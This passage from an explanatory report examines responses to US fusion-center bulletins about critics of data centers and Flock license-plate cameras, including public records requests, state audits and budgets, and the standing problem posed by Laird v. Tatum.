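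### Official responses through December 2026

Press coverage mentions no hearing, official audit, lawsuit or policy change in response to the data center bulletins. It includes only short statements from the FBI and the Philadelphia police, neither of which promised a review. A legislator's letter or an internal inquiry could have gone unreported, but there is no public sign that any center withdrew or corrected a bulletin.

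Officials have paid more attention to the cameras than to the monitoring of people who oppose them. Representative Lauren Boebert, a Colorado Republican, introduced a bill to limit Flock and similar systems. Senator Ron Wyden asked for a privacy review of a separate license plate program run through a White House anti-drug effort. A federal judge ruled that a police officer's search of Flock data without a warrant was unconstitutional. These steps could reduce what police learn from the cameras but would not stop a fusion center from listing a town hall in a bulletin.

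Advocates have focused on the federal government. On September 25, the first anniversary of NSPM-7, Defending Rights and Dissent sent every congressional office a 19-page report on the FBI, according to Common Dreams' *Marking One Year of NSPM-7, Rights Advocates Call On Congress*. The group mainly targeted FBI "assessments", preliminary inquiries that agents can open without a factual basis for suspecting a crime and in which they can use informants. Tighter rules on assessments would affect the FBI-led task forces on which local police serve, but not the bulletins that state and city fusion centers write themselves.

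In October, the Brennan Center published *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent*, in which Patel (2026) argues that a presidential order, presumably NSPM-7, has activated the cooperation between federal, state and local police established after September 11 and turned it against the administration's political opponents. The antifa bulletin from southeast Florida supports this argument, since its analysts reproduced a presidential order in full.

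The camera bulletins fit Patel's argument less well. They traveled through the network built after September 11, but the published passages do not cite NSPM-7 or any other presidential order. Many of Flock's opponents are conservatives, including Boebert and the commentator Tucker Carlson, who gave $1,000 to the legal defense of the man accused in Suffolk. Local analysts appear to have written about the campaign without White House instruction, because people were breaking cameras and perhaps because police value the cameras.

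### Records requests

Public records requests have been the most productive remedy so far. The wide circulation of bulletins can harm the public, but 404 Media's request to New Mexico shows that it can also help, because every agency that receives a bulletin may have to release its copy. A reporter who is refused in one state can try another.

The results of public records requests vary by state law and agency. Under Florida's open records law, the Central Florida Intelligence Exchange gave The Nation a list of its intelligence reports, which the magazine published in *How Homeland Security Blurs Jurisdictions*. Another Florida agency withheld similar records, and the magazine sued. Even a list of titles is useful, because requesters can then ask for a specific report by name.

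Requests are slow, though. The Orange County bulletin became public three months after the center issued it, probably long after the meeting it was written for. A resident who receives a bulletin has no right to make the center correct it.

### State audits and budgets

A state legislature can require regular disclosure even when no one has asked for it. The Minnesota Fusion Center (2024) reported to legislators on its budget, staff, publications, audit findings and requests for data, along with the surveillance technologies and commercial databases it uses. Including the technologies and databases matters because critics of Maine's audits complained that auditors there looked only at sample documents.

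Without such a report, the public may know little about a fusion center. In New Jersey, for example, the State Police run the center, and its budget does not appear separately in the public state budget, according to the NJ Spotlight News op-ed *Audit needed of NJ’s ROIC intelligence center* (2022). The op-ed called for the center to stop "intelligence-led" policing until it met standards of transparency. In 2026, the State Police were among the agencies circulating warnings about camera critics nationwide.

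An audit would help most if it covered bulletins as well as personal files. Auditors could sample bulletins on political movements and check whether each claim has a source, whether the source supports it, and whether the center told recipients about later corrections. For example, they could have compared Colorado's phrase "DeFlock efforts" with DeFlock's activities.

States have more control over the centers through funding than through audits. The ACLU argues that the administration needs state and local help to carry out NSPM-7, so governors and mayors can hinder it by refusing. This is sound advice about federal requests, but a governor who wanted to prevent bulletins like those on Flock would also have to give new instructions to the state's own analysts. A legislature could make part of a center's budget depend on following those instructions.

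Budgets can also increase monitoring. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, increased funding for the state's main fusion center by $527,000 to expand its monitoring of social media and domestic extremism, according to the NYCLU, the ACLU's New York affiliate. Congress could attach conditions to federal grants, as the Brennan Center proposed in 2022, but conditions only help if someone checks whether the centers comply.

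### Lawsuits and *Laird v. Tatum*

Standing is a serious obstacle for people who challenge a bulletin in federal court. They must show that the government's conduct has injured them or is about to. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court applied this requirement to a US Army program that collected information on civilian political activity. Much of the information came from news reports and from agents who attended public meetings, so the program resembled open-source monitoring by fusion centers.

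The plaintiffs argued that the program's existence discouraged people from exercising their First Amendment rights. The Court held, five to four, that this "chill" was not enough and that a plaintiff had to show "specific present objective harm or a threat of specific future harm".

Suppose a Philadelphia resident reads about the data center bulletin, decides not to attend a hearing because of it, and sues. Under *Laird*, a federal court would probably dismiss the case without deciding whether the bulletin was lawful. The resident chose to stay home, and the bulletin did not name anyone or order police to act against a particular person. The result would probably be the same for someone who skipped a council meeting in Orange County.

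The case would be stronger if police had arrested the resident for speaking, or if an employer had dismissed the resident after seeing a police report. The driver in Florida might also have a better claim, but would need evidence that police investigated because of the driver's activism rather than the device or the software. Plaintiffs with standing can still lose on the merits, as Wiley Gill and others did when they challenged the standard for suspicious activity reports.

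George Loder won his case in Maine as a police employee suing over retaliation, under a law that people monitored by a fusion center cannot use. A person is in a better position to sue after an agency refuses their records request, because the refusal is a specific injury that state open records laws generally allow a court to review. For most critics of data centers or cameras, a suit over records is therefore the more realistic first case, and the documents it produces may be the only way to learn whether police did anything to them in particular.
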